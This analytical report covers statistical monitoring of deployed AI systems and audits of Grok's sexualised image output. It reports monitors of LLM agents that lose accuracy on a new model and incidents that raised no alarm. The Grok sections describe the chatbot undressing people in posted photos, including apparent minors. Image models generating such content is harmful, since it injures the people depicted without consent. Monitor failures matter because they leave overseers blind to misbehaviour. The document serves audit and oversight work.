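A detector can also lose recall without any update, because the system's outputs have changed. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a weakening detector at Pinterest, their estimates stayed right on average, but only because the sample still included low-scoring items. In the example log, detecting anything from such a sample would take years. Rerunning the saved inputs is a quicker but partial check. The reruns produce about 400 failures from the current system, and the share that the detector flags measures its current recall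 to within about four percentage points, but only for failures like those already known.

### Letting the monitor guess what changed

All four checks require the operator to decide in advance what to look at. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what to look at from the data. At each step it picks a possible time for a change, trains a classifier to distinguish records before that time from those after it, and bets that the next record will look more like the later ones. It compares each new record with a small calibration set from before monitoring began. In one version, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the ambiance, and the monitor bets on the answers.

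A new $1 bet starts with every record, so the total stake keeps growing and a false alarm is eventually certain. The method therefore limits how often false alarms occur. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 1/α, the average run before a false alarm is at least 1/α records, as long as the calibration set is large enough. At 2,500 sampled records a week, an average of at most one false alarm a year requires a threshold of 130,000.

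The researchers tested the method on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and real clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at a San Francisco hospital. The scribe data covered 60 days before and after a known model update. The adaptive monitors detected the update sooner than monitors with a fixed measure. The proposed questions suggested that doctors were making fewer edits to restructure notes and cut irrelevant material, which matched what the rheumatologists reported.

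An operator who didn't know about the update could not have been sure of that explanation, because doctors also edit less when they trust a tool too much and stop checking it. *WATCH*, another paper on monitoring deployed AI, lists weak diagnosis among the limitations of existing methods. The changes in these experiments were also large. Mentions of ambiance rose from 52% of reviews to 88%, and birds with yellow bills from 17% of photographs to 64%. The calibration sets held 30 records. A set that size drawn from the example log would almost certainly contain no failures, and doubling the log's failure rate would change one record in 10,000.

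### Monitors that stop working on a new model

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, shows that a detector can perform badly on a system it was not calibrated on. The monitors learn from healthy runs what an agent's next step usually looks like, then apply the CUSUM rule to how surprising each step is. Dubey calibrated the main monitor on agents built on Qwen2.5 7B and used it on agents built on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and planted faults. Its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than chance, and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the Llama agents raised its AUROC to 0.885, so the faults were detectable.

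An operator would notice a 75% alarm rate immediately and could fix it by recalibrating the monitor. This doesn't require labelled failures, because recalibration needs only healthy runs and almost every record in a deployment log is harmless. But if an update introduces a common failure, recalibrating on the new version's runs would make the monitor treat that failure as normal.

The result comes from one researcher's preprint on text-only agents, mostly with mock tools and planted faults, and it doesn't show that moving a monitor to a new setting always ruins it. On AFTraj-2K, a set of agent runs from another project, the unchanged monitors had an AUROC of 0.745, so their ranking largely carried over. The threshold did not carry over, and when it was set for 5% false alarms, the main monitor caught only 4.8% of failures. Moving from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to one with 3 billion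 also reduced the monitor to chance, but recalibration raised the AUROC only to 0.556, which suggests that the smaller model's failures were hard to detect anyway.

Checks against an agent's own records worked better after the model changed. One of Dubey's programs recomputes the total that an agent reports from the tool results it received, and another confirms that the agent made every required call. Without retuning, these checks caught all 110 failures of the Llama agents and wrongly flagged none of ten successful runs. Zero false positives in ten runs is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 26%, though the checks also flagged none of 64 successful runs by Qwen agents. The checks work only for tasks where a program can determine what the agent should have done.

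### Incidents that raised no alarm

Some failures do not show up in monitoring. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulators, company reports and the press, and classed 19 (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert fired and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. In March 2023, for example, developers using GPT-4 noticed changes in how it followed instructions and wrote code, although nobody had announced an update. Bajaj reports that the change came to light through forum posts about a week after it began.

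None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, because crashes and delays trigger ordinary software alerts, but 62% of the 13 safety and compliance incidents were silent. All five failures of evaluation systems were silent, but Bajaj defines that category as cases where the measurement is broken. Excluding that category, the overall share of silent failures falls to 14 of 31, or 45%.

Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second person labelled 20 of them, but only by type of failure. The sources also include the inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office's 1999 accounting system, which is not a language model. A collection of public incidents also cannot show what share of all failures are silent. Operators who get an alert may fix the problem before anyone outside hears of it, which makes silent failures look more common than they are. Failures that nobody has noticed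 cannot appear in the collection.

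## What have audits of deployed image generators found?

Most image generators return their images privately, so outsiders cannot collect a sample of their output. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also has a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking it to undress people in photographs that others had posted, and the account published the results as replies. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from the account in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The article presents two audits of these images, one by the New York Times and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit.

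### A common class and a rare one

The CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January, so each sampled image represents about 231 posted ones. It used an AI tool to help classify them. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or sexual fluids. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts.

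| | All sexualised images | Those that appeared to show children |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the sample | 12,995 | 101 |
| Share of the sample | 65% | 0.5% |
| Estimated total | 3,002,712 | 23,338 |
| 95% interval from sampling error alone | 2.97 to 3.03 million | About 19,000 to 28,000 |

The same sample gives a margin of error of 1% for the common class and about 20% for the rare one. This is because the margin for a rare class, as a fraction of the estimate, is about 1.96/√k, where k is the number of examples found. A failure as rare as those in the example log would have appeared only about twice in the sample.

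These intervals do not account for incorrect verdicts. *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), an article on the news site Creati.ai, reports that the CCDH's tool had an F1 of 95% for identifying sexualised images. With that F1, the true total would be 3.3 million if precision was perfect and recall was about 90%, or 2.7 million if recall was perfect and precision was about 90%. Classification error could therefore shift the estimate by 10%, ten times the sampling margin, but sexualised images would still be the majority.

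The estimate for children is much less reliable, because the reported F1 does not cover judgements of age. If the tool wrongly put 0.25% of the other images into the child class, those errors would account for about 50 of the 101 images in that class. The same error rate among the 7,005 images that were not sexualised would account for only about 18 of the 12,995 classed as sexualised. If the tool instead recognised only half of the sexualised images of children, the sample contained about 202, and the estimated total would be nearly 47,000. Correcting for these errors, for example with the Rogan-Gladen estimator, would require the tool's error rates for apparent age.

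In South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, a CCDH spokesperson said the sample was "manually reviewed", while the CCDH's results table describes "AI-assisted analysis". Both could be true if people reviewed only the images the tool flagged. In that case, nobody would have looked for children among the 12,894 sexualised images classed as adult. Even if people reviewed 300 of those at random and found no children, the rule of three would still allow for up to 129 missed images of children, more than the 101 found.

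### Why the audits give different figures

The New York Times used one model to find images containing women and another to decide whether an image was sexual. Its article links to Grounding DINO, an object detector, and to OpenAI's moderation tool. The newspaper applied both models to 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January, then reviewed a selection by hand. AI Forensics, a research organisation, had already published a third audit, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). *Grok Unleashed* collected 20,000 images without filtering by content and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to describe the people in each one.

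| | CCDH | New York Times | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Dates of posting | 29 December to 8 January | 1 to 7 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| What counted | Anyone in a sexual situation or revealing clothing, or sexual fluids | Sexual images of women | Anyone in minimal attire |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |

Much of the gap between the CCDH's 65% and the newspaper's 41% is probably because the newspaper counted only images of women. In the AI Forensics sample, 81% of the images with people in minimal attire showed women. If the same share of the CCDH's sexualised images showed women, then about 53% of its sample showed sexualised women. The other 12 percentage points could come from the different dates and definitions, or from images that the newspaper's models missed.

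The newspaper's two models formed a cascade, so an image was counted only if both flagged it. If each model had a recall of 90%, with independent misses and no false positives, a measured share of 41% would correspond to a true share of about 51%. The newspaper calls its estimate conservative, which fits this design. Its manual review, meant to verify that the models had identified images correctly, would reveal misses only if it included images they had not flagged. A larger sample would not correct for missed images. If the 525,000 images were a random sample, the sampling margin would be about 0.13 percentage points, far smaller than the possible error from the models.

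The audits differ more on children. Gemini classified 2% of the AI Forensics images, or about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud examined these by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of the CCDH's rate. At 0.15%, the CCDH's 4.6 million images would include about 7,000. Sampling error can't explain the whole difference, because 30 is compatible with an expected count of roughly 20 to 43, and the CCDH's rate implies more than 90. The dates might explain some of it, because most of the AI Forensics period came before the surge that followed Musk's posts on 31 December. The hand check may also have removed false positives that remain in the CCDH's count, or Gemini may have classified some children as adults. Nobody checked the images classified as over 18 for missed children, except any that were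 among 100 images checked for the overall figures.

Engadget points out that the CCDH did not consider the prompts, so its figure of 3 million sexualised images includes invented people as well as real ones. It would also include the picture of himself in a bikini that Musk shared. The figure therefore does not show how many people were undressed without their consent, although heise online's *Analyses* describes the images as "sexualized deepfakes". If an audit defines failure as a sexualised image of a real person who did not agree to it, reviewers need the original photograph and the request as well as the output, and even these may not show whether the person agreed.

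### What public posts leave out

Grok also generates images in its own app and on its website, where only the user sees them. An outsider who samples posts on X never sees these images, so weighting the sample cannot bring them into the estimate. They also seem to differ from the public ones. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) describes images and videos from Grok Imagine, xAI's separate generation tool, that showed full nudity and sexual acts and were far more explicit than those on X. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) reports topless images of girls on a dark web forum, whose users said they had made them with Grok. Neither finding gives a rate, because nobody outside xAI knows how many private images Grok made.

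Public posts are also deleted over time, which reduces further exposure to the images but leads later audits to underestimate how many the generator produced. On 15 January, 29% of the 101 sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. An auditor who started collecting that day would have estimated a total of about 6,800 instead of 23,338.

### Restrictions and investigations

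X and xAI did not respond to the New York Times's request for comment. By 9 January, X had restricted image generation by the Grok account to paying users. On 14 January, it said it had stopped the account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, and that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. These restrictions did not cover the app or the website.

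AI Forensics reported that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Some of the fall may reflect a change in who was requesting images, since it followed the restriction to paying users. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, so a monitor that counted only bikinis would overstate the improvement. South West Londoner cites tests by the Guardian in which Grok still removed clothing from pictures of women, though such tests don't measure how often it does so.

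Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X over Grok deepfakes on 12 January. The duties under examination include reassessing risks before making significant changes to a service and taking down illegal content swiftly (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The investigation had entered a new phase by 14 October without a final decision, according to *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026).

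The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act was still open in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that X's three risk reports under the Act never assessed Grok. A regulator can establish such an omission from documents alone, without estimating a failure rate. Since 2 December, EU law has also banned AI systems that are designed to make non-consensual intimate images or that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. Deciding whether safeguards are reasonable may well require evidence about how often they fail.

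### Requests sent to decoys

Outsiders can also study what people ask image generators to do. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, hosts 1.5 million "Spaces", web pages where anyone can try a model. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) ran decoy image-editing Spaces for a week. These recorded each request and returned an error message instead of generating an image.

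After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. The vision-language model Gemma 4 classified them, and people checked a subset. The model classed 73% of the requests (about 790) as sexual. Of these, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph, and 6.7% (about 53) targeted a minor. Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of requests, so a celebrity detector would miss nearly all the victims.

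These figures measure demand, but a failure also depends on what the system returns. In a separate test, Bouchaud and Semenzin gave nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and asked for a topless version. Seven models complied. The researchers also used a language model to read the code of popular Spaces that output images or video, and found that 3% checked their outputs for explicit content and none checked the requests. These results suggest that many such requests would succeed on real Spaces, but they don't show how often. Seven out of nine is compatible with a true compliance rate from 40% to 97%, and a model's response to one simple request may not predict its response to others.

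Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound for such Spaces, because they did not advertise theirs as sexual. That seems plausible for Spaces advertised as sexual, but less certain for ordinary ones. After receiving an error message, someone making a sexual request might have reworded it and tried again, adding a new request to the count, while someone who wanted a background removed might have gone to another site. The percentages also describe distinct requests rather than uses, because the study removed duplicates.

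### Video and assistants

Research on video has also relied on what users share. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines a board on the forum 4chan where people ask others to make sexual images of real individuals. It uses a cascade of three detectors. The first selects explicit images, the second picks out those that are entirely synthetic, and the third looks for real photographs in which AI has altered only parts of the body. The study finds that video is a growing part of this material. Its data cover only what circulates on one board, so they can't be used to estimate how often any particular generator produces such videos or refuses to.

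The harm an assistant does may not be visible in any single conversation. In a risk assessment of Grok, Common Sense Media (2026) criticises relationship levels and "streaks" that unlock special clothing for a character, because they encourage dependency and unhealthy attachment. To detect this kind of harm, an auditor would have to sample users and follow their conversations over time, which requires much more personal data than sampling single conversations.

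### Who can sample what

| Auditor | What it can sample | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Stored requests and outputs, including private ones | Privacy rules, deleted records, and its own interest in the result |
| Regulator | Records that it orders a company to keep or hand over | Its legal powers, and what the company stored |
| Outsider | Public posts, its own test requests, and requests to decoys | No access to private use, and platforms that block collection |

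Only xAI could draw one random sample across X, the app and the website. A regulator might come close if it obtained the underlying records. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that the European Commission ordered X to preserve all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. But regulators often receive a company's own summary instead. Ofcom (2026) describes a quarterly report from X on how it handled suspected hate and terror content. The report covers only content that users had reported, which introduces verification bias.

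Even public posts can be hard to collect. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexual AI images on the platform. X also sued the CCDH in 2023 over an earlier study that used the platform's data. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending when the Grok audits appeared.

Protecting users' privacy limits what an auditor can calculate. Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded no accounts, device identifiers or internet addresses, so nobody can identify the people who used their decoys. But they also can't tell whether the 53 requests about minors came from 50 people or five. If a few people sent most of the requests, the percentages are much less certain than a sample of 1,081 suggests. On X, where accounts are public, Bouchaud could report that the 20,000 images came from about 8,500 users. The Centre for Information Resilience's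 *Grok'd* examined the twenty most prolific users, six of whom had joined in 2025. It recommends that platforms monitor high-volume accounts first, which would help them find failures but not estimate the failure rate.

More precise estimates can also expose reviewers to more harmful images. Halving the CCDH's 20% margin of error for sexualised images of children would take about 400 such images instead of 101, from a sample of about 80,000, and reviewers would have to look at all 400 if people confirmed every one. Bouchaud and Semenzin used a model to classify requests partly to spare their team this kind of exposure. Bouchaud also withheld the worst Grok outputs from publication, which protects the people in them but prevents other researchers from checking the classifications.

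Only specialists can judge some images. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (2026) report that they can often tell that an abuse image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know that the event never happened. For images on X, the Grok account showed where they came from, but an image from a dark web forum carries no such evidence. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes inspecting a suspect model's parameters and internal representations without generating any images, an approach similar to the MIT and Thorn method. The paper leaves controlled experiments on the full combination of checks to future work.
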